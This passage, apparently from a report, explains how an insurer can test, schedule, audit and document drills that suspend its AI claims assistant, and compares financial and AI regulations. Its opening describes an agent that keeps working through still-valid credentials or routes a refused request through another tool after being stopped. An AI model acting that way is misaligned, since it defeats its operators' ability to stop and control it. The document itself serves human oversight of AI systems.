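Stopping an agent's program may not stop its work, a problem that barely arises in the older cases. Google's faulty check could do no more damage once Google had turned it off, but an agent may hold credentials that still work after its program has stopped, and may have started jobs elsewhere that use them. If one tool refuses a request, the agent may also finish the task with another tool that its credentials allow, whereas an ordinary program usually just repeats the failed call. The stop should therefore include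 cancelling the agent's credentials. Staff can test this by trying each credential afterwards and checking that the receiving service refuses it.

The insurer should not copy every remedy from these companies. After their outages, Cloudflare and Google both planned to make more checks fail open, letting requests through when a check breaks. That suits a company for which an outage is the main harm, but the insurer's letter tool should default to "off". Cloudflare later chose between failing open and failing closed case by case, depending on whether a reduced service was better than none.

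## How can a suspension path be tested on a live system?

Many of the failures described so far began as latent faults, and the way to find them is to use the switch on purpose when nothing is wrong. For the insurer, that eventually means turning off the claims assistant while customers are using it. Several easier tests should come first, because they can find simpler faults without affecting anybody.

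### Five levels of testing

| Level | What the insurer does | What it can show | What it cannot show |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discussion exercise | Staff talk through an imagined emergency | Missing phone numbers, unclear authority, orders nobody can carry out | Whether any switch works |
| Automated check at each release | A program turns off each flag in a test environment and sends a request | Whether the new code obeys the flag and runs without the missing part | Whether the live servers have the same settings |
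| Test copy | Engineers stop a copy of the whole assistant under artificial traffic | Whether the parts work together, even with the flag service down | Anything that nobody put in the copy |
| Small share of live traffic, or one region | Engineers stop the assistant for some customers | Whether the stop works with the real settings | Whether the fallback can carry the full load |
| Full live drill | The person on call stops the whole assistant | Propagation time, coverage and the fallback's capacity on that day | Whether anybody would decide to stop in a real emergency |

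A discussion exercise takes a couple of hours. Staff pick an order the insurer might receive, such as to stop serving customers in one country, and work out who would do what. It helps to set the exercise on a Sunday night, with the head of claims on a plane. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report, recommends that AI developers set escalation protocols and run regular training exercises. It also found that the industry's safety frameworks lack clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. The insurer's procedure has the same gap if staff spend half an hour arguing about whether an imagined fault is bad enough to stop the assistant.

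The automated check is a short program:

```
# Before every release, in a test environment
for task in [chat, night queue, letters]:
    turn off the flag for task
    wait 45 seconds
    send a marked request for task
    require: the model received nothing
    require: the fallback answered, or the job is waiting
    require: the other two tasks still work
    turn the flag back on
cut off the flag service and restart the servers
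require: every task follows its default
```

The requirement that the other tasks still work is meant to catch bugs like the one that took down part of Cloudflare's network when engineers switched off a rule. The last two lines catch a default that would turn the assistant back on. But the program checks only the tasks on its list, so it would miss the fraud team's tool.

Engineers can break things more freely on a test copy. *Scaling Mobile Chaos Testing with AI-Driven Test Execution* (Marcano, Mikowicz et al., 2026) describes how Uber does this for its phone apps. An AI system operates the app as a customer would, while another tool makes background services fail. Since early 2024, Uber has run more than 180,000 such tests and found 23 weaknesses, 12 of them bad enough to stop people requesting a trip or ordering food. In about 70% of the weaknesses, the failure of a supposedly non-critical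 service damaged a core function. The insurer would have the same problem if its chat crashed because the letter tool was off. Two of the weaknesses crashed the app in ways that tests of the servers alone could not detect, so the insurer should also test its stop through the customer's screen.

Uber limits these faults to requests from test accounts, because a fault in real traffic could strand a rider. Marcano and colleagues accept that a test environment cannot fully reproduce the live one. The insurer's test copy would probably lack the fraud team's tool, as the automated check does, because nobody remembered it.

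Testing on live traffic removes that problem, and the test can start with 1% of the assistant's traffic. At peak, that is 24 requests a minute, which is enough to show that the stop works. If the fallback is broken, few customers are affected. But a claim status page that can handle 24 requests a minute may still fail at 2,400, so the insurer has to increase the share in steps until it reaches 100%.

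### One drill, step by step

Suppose the insurer holds its first full drill on a Tuesday at 9 p.m. At that hour chat receives 10 requests a second and the night queue has started, so a single stop tests both chat and the queue. The stop lasts ten minutes and sends about 6,000 requests to the fallback.

The drill needs a hypothesis that the result could contradict. Here it is that once the engineer on call turns the assistant off, every program stops calling the model within a minute, no letter leaves, and the fallback copes. The insurer also decides in advance what counts as a pass:

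| Measure | Expected | Pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Propagation time | Up to 30 seconds | No new model call starts more than 45 seconds after the switch |
| Coverage | Every model call | The supplier's usage record has no calls from the insurer after 60 seconds |
| Letters | All held | A marked test letter is still waiting when the drill ends |
| Night queue | About 50 files waiting | Every file runs afterwards, once |
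| Fallback backlog | 27 callers waiting | At most 40 callers waiting, none for more than 12 minutes |

The backlog figure assumes that chat customers want the same things as they do at peak. At ten requests per conversation, ten requests a second amount to 3,600 conversations an hour, and a tenth of those, 360, need a claims handler. If 20 handlers on shift serve 200 customers an hour, the queue grows by 27 in ten minutes and the last customer waits eight minutes.

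The abort rule protects customers if the estimate is wrong. One named person, other than the engineer on call, watches the telephone queue and can end the drill without asking anyone. That person must end it if 60 callers are waiting, if someone with a burst pipe cannot get through within two minutes, or if an unrelated fault begins elsewhere in the company.

The drill then runs as follows:

1. In the week before, engineers rehearse the stop on the test copy and in one region. If they find a fault, they repair it and postpone the full drill.
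2. The drill's leader tells the claims supervisors, the network and security teams and the model's supplier when it will happen, so that nobody mistakes it for an attack. The engineer on call knows only that it will be that week.
3. At 8:50 p.m. a computer outside the insurer's network starts sending a marked question to each of the 20 application servers every five seconds. These probes must get normal answers before the stop, or their failure to get answers afterwards would prove nothing.
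4. The leader adds a marked file to the night queue, and a letter addressed to the insurer's own office that is due to go out at 9:05.
5. At 9:00 the leader telephones the engineer on call and orders a full stop. The engineer follows the written procedure, with their own login and no help. An observer notes when the engineer answers, finds the right page and operates the switch.
6. Every probe should now get the fallback. The last normal answer from each server gives its propagation time to within five seconds.
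7. The observer checks that the marked file and letter are still waiting, and asks the supplier for its record of calls from the insurer's account.
8. Ten minutes after the switch, the engineer turns the assistant back on, one region at a time. Staff check that all 20 servers answer normally, that the marked letter leaves once, and that the waiting files run.
9. Within a week the team reviews the results. Each missed criterion gets an owner and a deadline, and the team repeats the failed part after the repair.

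The supplier's record is the most useful evidence in the list because it covers calls that never pass through the insurer's gateway. Suppose it contains 35 calls between 9:01 and 9:10, while the insurer's logs contain none. The drill has failed because the suspension missed these calls, and the team uses their times and key to trace them to the fraud investigators' tool.

AWS takes a similar approach in a service that moves traffic away from an Availability Zone, one of the separate groups of data centres within a region. Customers who let AWS do this automatically must also accept practice runs, in which AWS moves their live traffic for 30 minutes about once a week, according to AWS's *How zonal autoshift and practice runs work*. The customer must first choose an alarm that tracks the application's health during the run, as AWS's *Alarms for practice runs* explains. If the alarm goes off,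 AWS stops the run and restores the traffic. AWS does not count a run as a success if a blocking condition interrupts it, and the insurer should treat its own aborted drills the same way.

### What regular live drills have achieved

*Maelstrom* (Veeraraghavan, Meza and colleagues, 2018) describes a system Facebook used to drain a data centre by redirecting its traffic to healthy ones. Facebook tested the system on live traffic several times a week, each time choosing the data centre that had gone longest without a test and varying the hour and duration. Every quarter it ran a harsher "storm test" that cut a data centre off completely.

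The first tests covered only the web servers. They took more than ten hours, and previously unknown dependencies between systems kept interrupting them. After about four years, Facebook could move all user-facing traffic out of any data centre in less than 40 minutes. It had also used the same procedures in more than 100 real disasters. In one, cable cuts removed over 85% of the network capacity between a data centre and the rest of Facebook. Staff moved most user-facing traffic in about 17 minutes and everything else within an hour and a half.

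Before regular testing began, real emergencies often took longer to handle because the tools had "atrophied" as the software around them changed. Veeraraghavan and colleagues also found that the tests revealed dependencies better than log analysis did. In one test, operators restored web traffic before a service it relied on, and users' requests produced errors for more than five hours, until someone restored that service too. Restoring traffic generally took longer than draining it. Web traffic took 10 minutes to drain and 50 to restore, because the returning servers had empty caches. The insurer's drill should therefore time the restart as carefully as the stop.

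Two of Facebook's rules would transfer easily. First, each step in a procedure has one condition that must hold before it starts and another that must hold before it counts as finished, such as traffic having reached zero. Second, the system compares each step's duration with earlier runs and alerts an operator if the step takes longer than three-quarters of them did. If a stop at the insurer usually takes 25 seconds and one month takes 50, the system would alert an operator even though customers noticed nothing.

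Google's programme tests people and written plans as well as machines. It dates to 2006, according to *Google DiRT*, a chapter in an O'Reilly book. *Weathering the Unexpected*, Google's 2012 account, describes annual multi-day exercises in which staff deliberately caused failures and kept key experts and leaders from helping. In the first exercise, only one person found the emergency communications plan and joined the right conference call. In the next, more than 100 did, and Google learned that the conference line held only 40 callers.

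One scenario was an earthquake that cut off Google's headquarters. A system for approving internal requests moved successfully to another site, but it was useless because all the critical approvers, and the only people who could change the approvers, were at headquarters. The insurer would have the same problem if the two people who are allowed to approve a restart worked in the same office and a power cut closed it.

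*Uber's Failover Architecture* (2026) describes drills for the loss of a region, when Uber moves every city to the other region and shuts down less important services to make room. Engineers first block traffic to those services in steps from 0% to 100%, to check that the essential ones run without them. Then they rehearse the whole move, at quiet times and when the number of riders on trips is above 85% of its weekly peak. Uber had run about 43 such drills on the live system and more than 70 in staging while keeping the live service stable.

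*Preparing for the worst* (Fernandes and Binshtok, 2025), which describes a database failover test at the web-hosting company Vercel, argues that recovery plans mean little unless teams regularly exercise them on live workloads. Cloudflare ran small-team exercises to build up to its 200-person drill of emergency access, and the staff who write customer updates practised too.

These accounts all come from the companies themselves, and a company whose drills went badly would be less likely to publish. None compares similar teams with and without drills. The drills also test how well a service survives losing some of its parts, whereas an operator suspending an AI system wants it to stop for everybody. Still, Facebook's reduction from ten hours to 40 minutes is hard to explain without the repeated tests, because its engineers used them to find the dependencies that had slowed them down.

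### How often to test

Engineers who maintain industrial safety equipment have a standard formula for this. A gas detector, like an emergency stop, can have latent faults. Suppose such faults arrive at a constant rate of λ a year, and a test every *T* years finds and repairs them. The chance that the path is already broken at a time *t* after a test is 1 − e^(−λ*t*). Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, average this over the interval between tests. For a single switch, the result is:

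```
share of time broken = 1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)  ≈  λT / 2
```

This approximation works because about λ*T faults arise in each interval, on average halfway through, and stay hidden for the rest of it. The approximation slightly overstates the answer because a path that is already broken cannot break again.

With one fault every two years, λ is 0.5:

| Test interval | Share of time broken | Days a year | λ*T*/2 |
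| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly | 21% | 78 | 25% |
| Quarterly | 6% | 22 | 6% |
| Monthly | 2% | 7 or 8 | 2% |
| Weekly | 0.5% | About 2 | 0.5% |

When a yearly test finds a fault, the switch has been broken for six and a half months on average. The insurer would have been running the assistant all that time, believing it could stop the assistant if needed.

The rate of one fault every two years is an assumption, which the insurer can replace after a few years by dividing the number of faults its drills have found by the number of years. Brissaud, Barros and Bérenguer (2010), in *Probability of Failure of Safety-Critical Systems Subject to Partial Tests*, do this in a worked example with 24 oxygen sensors. Tests over four years find 51 faults, which is also about one every two years per sensor, but the rate for sensors is no guide to the rate for software.

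The formula also assumes that every test finds every fault, but a test that stops only 1% of traffic cannot do this. Brissaud and colleagues extend the formula to partial tests that find only a fixed share of the faults. If the insurer's monthly small-scale tests find half of them and a yearly full drill finds the rest, the path is broken about 12% of the time. Running the full drill every quarter cuts this to about 4%. That schedule is reasonable for the insurer because it interrupts the whole service only four times a year.

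While staff repair a broken switch, the assistant runs without it, which adds roughly λ times the repair time to the total. A repair that takes a month would add about 4%, twice as much as the faults that monthly tests leave hidden. Lundteigen and Rausand note that this addition disappears if the equipment is in a safe state during the repair. So if a drill finds that the flag doesn't turn off the letter tool, the insurer should turn the tool off some other way until the flag works.

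The constant-rate assumption fits software worst, because a flag usually breaks when somebody changes something, whereas metal can corrode at any time. Suppose the insurer releases new software 50 times a year and one release in 100 breaks the suspension path, which again gives one fault every two years. If the automated check catches 80% of those faults before release, the rate falls to one every ten years, and even yearly drills would leave the path broken only about 5% of the time.

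The insurer should therefore repeat the relevant test after each change that could affect the path, such as new software, a new model version or supplier, a new program that calls the model, a new region, changes to permissions, or the departure of anyone named in the procedure. The power failure at Google's London data centre six days after a generator test is a reason not to rely on scheduled tests alone.

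Backup switches need tests of their own. The insurer's earlier list had eight controls, from the web application's flag to the supplier's cut-off. If each monthly drill uses a different control, each control is tested only once every eight months and, with the same fault rate, would be broken about 15% of the time. A second switch helps much less if one fault can disable both. Lundteigen and Rausand give an example with three sensors, of which two must work. One fault in ten affects all three sensors, and those shared faults account for about 87% of the chance that the system fails when needed.

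### What a run of clean drills proves

Suppose the insurer holds a drill every month for a year and all 12 succeed. At 95% confidence, this rules out only failure rates above 22%, because a suspension path that failed 22% of the time would still succeed in 12 drills in a row about one time in 20.

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the general rule for small medical trials in which no patient has a bad reaction, and cautions against concluding from such a trial that a treatment is harmless. Applied to suspension drills, the rule gives 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) as the highest failure rate consistent with *n* drills without a failure, at 95% confidence. Twelve clean drills give a limit of 22%, and a single failure among the 12 would raise it to 34%. Bringing the limit below 5% takes 59 clean drills, or almost five years of monthly drills.

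Even these limits are optimistic, because the rule treats each drill as independent of the others. If the same engineer stops the same servers at the same hour every month, the drills mostly repeat one another. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, study this problem for the software of a nuclear plant's protection system and conclude that assuming independence can make the results "extremely optimistic". Their model adds a second number, the chance that a failure on one test is followed by a failure on the next. Applied to the insurer's 12 clean drills, it gives these limits:

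| Chance that one failure follows another | Highest failure rate still consistent with 12 clean drills |
| --- | --- |
| Same as the failure rate, so drills are independent | 22% |
| 50% | 30% |
| 90% | 63% |
| 100% | 95% |

In the last row, the 12 drills provide no more evidence than one. The insurer cannot easily measure this number, but can lower it by changing the engineer, hour, region and backup switch for each drill.

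By the end of a five-year run of 59 drills, the insurer will probably have replaced the model several times, so the early drills will have tested a different system. An operator will therefore rarely be able to show statistically that its stop fails less than 5% of the time. It can make a stronger case by showing that it has found and repaired faults, that it tests the stop after each change, and that its backup switches share little with the main one.

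### Surprise drills and the decision to stop

The leader ordered the stop in the Tuesday drill, so the engineer showed that they could carry out an order, but nobody had to notice a fault or decide that it was serious. Those two steps took 25 of the 26 minutes in the insurer's earlier example, so a drill that began with an order would leave most of that time untested.

A surprise drill can test more of the chain. In one exercise, Google brought down several groups of servers and some offices without notice. The insurer could run a less disruptive drill, such as paging the engineer on call at 3 a.m. and timing the response. A measured time might then replace the guess that a manager takes ten minutes to answer. The insurer can also test detection without showing customers anything wrong, by adding ten known bad answers to the sample that the second model grades and checking whether the alarm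 sounds.

The decision to suspend is the hardest part to rehearse. The insurer could show an engineer the alerts and complaints that an imagined fault would produce and ask what they would do. This can expose unclear instructions, such as a rule that refers to "serious" errors without defining them. But an engineer who knows the customers are imaginary risks nothing by pressing the stop button, while in a real incident they might worry that a false alarm would send thousands of people to the telephones. Similarly, inspecting the stop button on the escalator near Boston would not have shown that riders would walk past it.

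Surprise drills can also do harm. An engineer who is used to frequent drills may mistake a real alarm for another one, and a real incident may begin during a drill. The supervisors who know about the drill should therefore be reachable throughout, and everyone should know an agreed phrase that means an event is real. It also seems wise to run only announced drills until the switch works reliably. Otherwise a surprise drill at night will mainly reveal technical faults that the team could have found during the day.

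### Do live drills harm customers?

Testing on a live system can do some harm. Google's exercises caused accidental outages and in some cases lost revenue, according to *Weathering the Unexpected*. Engineers disagree about whether the knowledge gained justifies the harm. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), a review of chaos engineering (deliberately causing failures to see how a system copes), reports that several authors have reservations about experimenting on live systems. Some recommend separate environments that copy real traffic. Others reply that only real traffic shows how resilient a system is. The review favors live experiments when engineers can control the fault, preferably at quiet times or when they can restore the system quickly.

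The insurer can roughly compare the wrong answers that more frequent drills avoid with the requests they send to the fallback. Suppose it moves from yearly to monthly full drills of ten minutes each, needs an emergency stop twice a year, and would take an hour longer to complete a stop at peak if the suspension path were broken. Suppose also that 5% of the 144,000 answers given in that hour are wrong. Monthly drills cut the chance of a broken path from 21% to 2%, which avoids about 2,800 wrong answers a year. The 11 extra drills send 264,000 requests to the fallback if held at peak, or 26,400 if held when traffic is a tenth of peak.

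At peak, the drills are worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least about 95 times as much harm as sending someone to the fallback. At quiet times the threshold is about 10 times. The earlier sections assumed a ratio of 100, which makes drills barely worthwhile at peak and clearly worthwhile at quiet times. The insurer still needs an occasional drill at peak, because a telephone service that copes at night may not cope with 1,440 calls an hour. The calculation leaves out the chance that a drill goes wrong, which is highest for the first few.

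Google reduces the harm from these tests by letting a team skip a test that it knows its service would fail, and counting the service as having failed. A team may not skip a test because it expects to pass. If the insurer knows that its status page cannot carry the full load, it learns nothing by sending customers there, and should increase the page's capacity first. Google also requires a plan for reversing each test and a review by technical staff from several teams.

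A full live drill would be dangerous for some systems. Brissaud and colleagues point out that testing a fire or toxic-gas detector under real conditions can create more danger than it prevents, so engineers rely on partial tests. A bank whose fraud screening has no good fallback and a company with driverless cars in traffic face a similar problem. The bank could test the switch on a copy that screens the same payments without acting on them. The car company could order one car to drive to a parking place and stop, then ten, before trying all the cars in a district. Both would have to accept that some faults will stay hidden until a real emergency.

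### Drills for copies the operator does not control

No probe from outside can reach the model on the loss adjusters' tablets. If there were 200 tablets, the insurer could send them all a harmless instruction to confirm receipt and count the replies after a day. If 188 confirmed, it would have 12 to trace, which might be in a drawer or in use without a connection.

A confirmation shows only that the message arrived. To test the stop itself, the insurer could turn the model off on ten tablets whose users have agreed, and keep another ten offline for more than 24 hours to check that the app then does not run.

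A company that supplies software to customers' own servers can test the people in the path by asking each customer's emergency contact to reply within a set time. It should treat a wrong address as a fault in the path. The insurer should also test its model's supplier by asking it, on a Sunday night, to cut off a spare key. That would replace the earlier guess of hours with a measured time. If strangers have downloaded open weights, the developer has nobody to call, and no drill can show that it is able to stop them.

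## What record should a test leave for an auditor or regulator?

An auditor, or a regulator looking into a complaint a year after a test, has only the written record to go on. That record must let an outsider check the result without trusting the people who ran the test.

The auditor needs to know whether the stop is well designed and whether it worked throughout the period under review. Managers of US public companies already face similar questions about their financial controls. An SEC rule, *Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2003), requires them to report on those controls in every annual report.

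The insurer can answer the design question with documents that exist before any drill: a list of every program that calls the model, the controls and what each one doesn't cover, the written procedure, the lists of permissions, and an estimate of how many callers the fallback can take. If the auditor compares them and finds a batch job on the list of programs that no control reaches, the design fails.

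The question about the whole period is harder, because a drill covers ten minutes of one evening. A log of changes helps an auditor judge whether the drill's result holds for the rest of the year. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to record when each material software change was made, who made it, who approved it and what it was. The insurer could add the result of the automated check that runs before each release.

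The auditor should then compare the whole log with the whole set of check results. Suppose engineers skipped the check for 3 of the year's 50 releases. An auditor who samples 10 releases has about an even chance of picking at least one of the three. A short program can compare all 50 in a second and find all three.

### A specimen record

Here is how the insurer might record its first full drill. The "fingerprint" is a short code that shows whether anybody has altered a text.

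```
FULL DRILL 1, CLAIMS ASSISTANT            Tuesday 10 November 2026

System       Release 117, in service from 3 November
             build 809; model's full name and date; instructions 40;
             document index of 2 November; guardrail rules 9;
             flag settings 212; gateway rules 31
Scope        Chat, night queue, letters; all regions and customers
Not tested   Tablet app, supplier's cut-off, peak load
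Pass marks   Fixed 3 November; fingerprint sent to auditor that day
People       Gave the order: drill leader
             Operated the switch: engineer on call
             Could abort: claims supervisor
             Observed: internal audit

Switch log   20:50:00  Probes start; 20 of 20 servers answer normally
             21:00:00  Leader telephones the engineer
             21:00:20  Engineer answers
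             21:02:10  Engineer turns off all three functions
             21:02:40  Last of the 20 servers gives the fallback
             21:12:10  Engineer begins to turn the functions on again
             21:19:00  All 20 servers answer normally

Propagation  25 to 30 seconds (limit 45)                       PASS
Coverage     Model calls from 60 seconds after the switch:
             insurer's log 0, supplier's log 35 (limit 0)      FAIL
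Letters      6 held, with the test letter; each left once      PASS
Night queue  52 files held; 51 ran once, 1 ran twice           FAIL
Replies      80 cut off; application deleted the partial text
Fallback     At most 31 callers waiting, for up to 9 minutes   PASS
             20 handlers on shift, as on the last four Tuesdays
Deviations   Procedure linked to an old page; cost about a minute

Repairs      1. Fraud team's tool calls the supplier directly
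                First call 14 September. Tool off from 11 November
                Owner: fraud systems. Behind gateway 18 November
             2. Queue reran an interrupted file
                Owner: claims software. Repaired 17 November
             3. Old link in procedure
                Owner: on-call lead. Repaired 11 November
Retest       19 November, 21:00, ten minutes
             Supplier's log 0 calls; 49 files held, each ran once
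Result       Failed 10 November, passed retest 19 November
Sign-off     Drill leader, internal audit, head of claims,
             23 November
```

An auditor can learn more from this failure than from a clean pass. According to the supplier's log, the fraud tool made its first call on 14 September. The insurer therefore could not have stopped all its model calls for the 58 days from then until 11 November, so the answer to the auditor's second question is no for that period.

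The record should give counts as well as percentages, because the percentage depends on how busy chat is. Between 21:03:10 and 21:12:10, about 5,480 calls would normally have reached the model (5,400 from chat, 45 from the queue and 35 from the fraud tool), counting one call per request. The stop prevented all but the fraud tool's 35 calls, or 99.4%. If chat made only 54 calls in nine minutes in the middle of the night, and the queue and fraud tool made as many as before, the same stop would prevent 74%.

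Each field is there for a reason, and an operator under pressure could leave most of them out or dress them up.

| Field | Why it is there | How it could mislead | What the auditor can compare it with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System | A result applies only to the versions in the test | Engineers drill a simpler release | The change log |
| Scope and "not tested" | Readers should not assume more than the drill covered | The insurer omits whatever would fail | The list of programs that call the model |
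| Pass marks | A limit means little if staff choose it afterwards | Someone raises the limit after seeing the result | The fingerprint from 3 November |
| People | The stop depends on whoever is on duty | An expert stands in for the engineer on call | The rota |
| Switch log | It separates slow people from slow software | Someone types it the next day from memory | Telephone records and the flag service's own log |
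| Propagation | One server that misses the stop keeps answering | The probes skip a server | The list of live servers |
| Coverage | It shows whether the stop reached everything | The insurer uses only its own log | The supplier's log |
| Letters, queue, replies | Stopped work can still harm customers | Staff count only the jobs that finished properly | Job numbers before and after |
| Fallback | A stop that strands callers may be unusable | The insurer brings in extra handlers for the evening | Staffing on earlier Tuesdays |
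| Deviations and repairs | They show what the insurer learned | Staff close an item without fixing it | The retest |
| Sign-off | Somebody answers for the record | The team that built the assistant signs alone | The organisation chart |

### Making the record hard to change

To make the fingerprints, the insurer uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short code. Changing one character changes the code, and in practice nobody can construct a different text with the same code. A computer can link the lines of the switch log together like this:

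```
code[0] = hash("Drill 1, 10 November 2026")
code[n] = hash(code[n-1] + line[n])
```

If somebody later edits the fourth line, its code changes and so does every code after it. But whoever holds the log could recalculate the codes, so the insurer should send the last one to the auditor that same evening. The auditor can then check whether anybody has changed the log since, but not whether the lines were true when the computer wrote them.

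RTS 6 deals with false log entries by requiring trading firms to reconcile their own logs with information from trading venues, brokers and other business partners. The insurer could similarly check its log against the supplier's usage log, ideally sent straight to the auditor. Most suppliers charge by use and would lose money by leaving calls out, so their logs are fairly reliable evidence.

The clocks also need to agree. If the insurer's clock runs 20 seconds behind the probes' clock, a 25-second propagation time is recorded as 45 seconds or 5, depending on which clock timed the start.

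None of this reveals a drill that has no record. Suppose the path fails half of all drills, and the insurer discards the records of the failures. It needs about 24 drills to collect 12 clean records, and an auditor who sees only those 12 has no reason to worry. If the insurer has to number every drill and tell the auditor before it starts, it will have to explain any missing record.

### What financial regulators already ask for

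The insurer can base some of this on the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers the computer systems of banks, insurers and other financial firms. At least once a year, all but the smallest firms must test every system that supports a critical or important function. The testers can be employees if they are independent and have no conflict of interest. Firms must also have procedures for fixing the problems the tests reveal and for confirming that the fixes are complete.

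It is debatable whether the claims assistant supports a critical or important function, since it answers questions about claims but does not settle them. The letter tool, which tells customers about decisions, strengthens the case that it does.

Firms must also test their continuity plans, which cover how they keep operating through a disruption. They must do this at least yearly and after substantive changes to systems that support critical or important functions, according to Springlex's *Article 11 Response and recovery*, an unofficial copy of that part of DORA.

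A European Union technical standard requires firms' continuity tests to cover services from outside suppliers and, where relevant, political risks in a supplier's country. The US order that cut off Anthropic's models in June 2026 was such a risk. Firms' recovery plans must also cover a case in which a critical function's quality "deteriorates to an unacceptable level", which fits an assistant that quotes the wrong policy. Firms must document the test results and report any deficiencies to their management body.

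Like the drills at Facebook and Uber, though, these tests show whether a service can continue when parts of it fail. The insurer could pass them by showing that its status page and telephone lines cope without the assistant, even if it never showed that the assistant had stopped. The Tuesday drill tests both whether the service can continue and whether the assistant has stopped.

Selected firms must also undergo a staged attack on their live systems at least every three years, then give the authority a summary of the findings, the repair plans and documents showing that the test followed the rules. The authority then issues an attestation that the firm ran the test properly, which even a firm with serious weaknesses can receive. A regulator that adopts such attestations for AI suspension tests should state this limit clearly, because customers will read any certificate as a pass.

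RTS 6 comes much closer to a suspension path. A trading firm must have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders, at any or all of the markets it uses. To target the cancellation, it must know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is behind each order. *Kill functionality* (2017), an answer from ESMA, the EU's securities markets authority, explains that a firm can combine procedures and switches instead of using a single button, as long as one decision can withdraw all the orders immediately. The insurer would meet that test if one telephone call triggered both the flag and the gateway rule.

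Once a year the firm must assess itself and write a validation report. Its risk managers draft the report, internal auditors check it if the firm has any, and senior managers approve it. The firm must then fix the deficiencies the report lists. As part of the assessment, the firm tests whether its systems and controls, including the kill function, can withstand twice the highest volume of the past six months. For the insurer, that would mean 80 requests a second.

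The trading firm must run these stress tests without affecting its live systems. This is prudent because a test order can move a market price, but testing on a copy can miss problems that would occur in the live system.

Two other requirements in RTS 6 are worth borrowing. Firms must periodically test how staff with enough authority reach each other outside trading hours. At all times, compliance staff must be able to use the kill function or be in contact with someone who can.

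In its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), ESMA expects the yearly assessment to go through the rules article by article and give a reason for each conclusion. It also considers retesting good practice after a firm changes a kill switch's logic, replaces a supplier or retrains a model, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a material change. Firms that use a supplier's algorithm should keep the power to suspend it without the supplier's consent.

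The American rule on brokers' access to markets, which Knight Capital broke in 2012, relies more on the chief executive's signature. According to PolicyRisk's *SEC Keeps Brokers' Risk Paperwork Rolling Indefinitely*, brokers must document their risk controls, review them regularly, and keep a record of each review, and the chief executive must certify compliance once a year.

Such a signature may cover little. *3130. Annual Certification of Compliance and Supervisory Processes*, a related rule from FINRA, the US brokerage industry's own regulator, gives wording in which chief executives certify that their firm has processes to test the effectiveness of its policies periodically. They do not certify that any test succeeded. For the insurer, a better sentence would be "we stopped the assistant on 10 November, it failed in two ways, and we have repaired both."

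| | DORA | RTS 6 | US market-access rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence the firm produces | Test results, weaknesses and repairs | A yearly validation report and a log of changes | Written controls and a record of each review |
| Who checks inside the firm | Independent testers; the management body hears of deficiencies | Internal audit, then senior managers | The chief executive certifies |
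| What would be missing for an AI stop | Proof that the system stopped | A test on the live system | A stated test result |

Self-assessment has a mixed record. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) examined ten trading firms' self-assessments under RTS 6, seven years after the rules began to apply. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) reports that their quality had improved since 2018, but some firms had out-of-date policies and some skipped whole parts of the rules, such as outsourcing. Some firms' lists of algorithms did not name the people approved to operate them. External audits often produced recommendations that the firms then tracked. The published findings do not mention the kill function, so they offer no evidence on whether it worked.

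### Which AI rules could the record serve?

A similar record for the insurer's health pricing system could meet requirements in several articles of the EU AI Act once they start to apply. The insurer could file it with the technical documentation and logs that the Act requires.

| Rule | Which fields help | What the insurer would have to add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, Article 9: testing before launch | System, pass marks, results | A drill before the first customer |
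| AI Act, Article 14: a stop that ends in a safe state | Letters, queue, replies | A definition of "safe state" for prices, such as no customer left between two price lists |
| AI Act, Article 26: overseers with competence, training and authority | People, switch log | Training records |
| US bill: preserve weights and telemetry | System | Proof that the copies exist |
| US bill: notify operators and users | None | Who was told, when, and how the order affects them |
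| US bill: confirm that the company has obeyed | Coverage, propagation | A named person who confirms |

After a company confirms that it has carried out a stop order, the U.S. House of Representatives text of the American bill has the government verify this by audit, telemetry, on-site inspection or other forensic review. A company that has not practised might spend the first day of an emergency working out which logs to hand over and who can export them.

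The dates in the record would matter too, because the bill allows 30 days to repair technical defects. If the bill had covered the insurer, the insurer could have used the dates to show that it discovered the fraud tool on 10 November and moved it behind the gateway on 18 November. Fines would also depend partly on good faith and on whether the company reported the violation itself, which gives it some reason to keep an honest record.

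### Keeping evidence while fixing the fault

A real incident, unlike a drill, creates a conflict between customers, who need the fault fixed quickly, and investigators, who need to see the system as it was. When the insurer's engineers delete last year's policy wording from the search index, they fix the assistant but also destroy the best evidence of what went wrong.

Preserving evidence should not delay the stop. Ten minutes spent copying everything first would lead to 1,200 more wrong answers at peak, the same as a ten-minute wait for a second approval. A stop changes little by itself, so the order of work can be:

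1. Stop the assistant.
2. Turn off automatic deletion of logs, chats and old versions.
3. Copy the instructions, document index, flags, gateway rules and stored user memory.
4. Take one of the 20 servers out of service and leave it untouched.
5. Repair or roll back, and record each change with its time and author.

The fourth step reduces the insurer's capacity by a twentieth and gives the investigators a faulty server to examine. The remaining 19 servers would each handle about 2.1 requests a second at peak instead of 2.

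Automatic deletion is easy to forget. The American bill gives a company 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review a stop order, but Anthropic normally keeps prompts and answers from Fable 5 for only 30 days. Without a hold on deletion, part of the evidence could disappear before the filing deadline, which is a good reason for the bill's duty to preserve telemetry.

But "weights and telemetry" would not capture every kind of fault. The insurer's fault was in its documents and Grok's, in July 2025, was in its instructions, so a copy of the weights alone would not have explained either. If the bill moves forward, its drafters could easily add instructions, settings and connected documents to that wording.

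The insurer cannot freeze the model it rents, but it can keep the model's full name and date and the exact text it sent and received, and ask the supplier to preserve that version. If investigators rerun those requests on a later version, the fault may not recur, and they may learn nothing from its absence.

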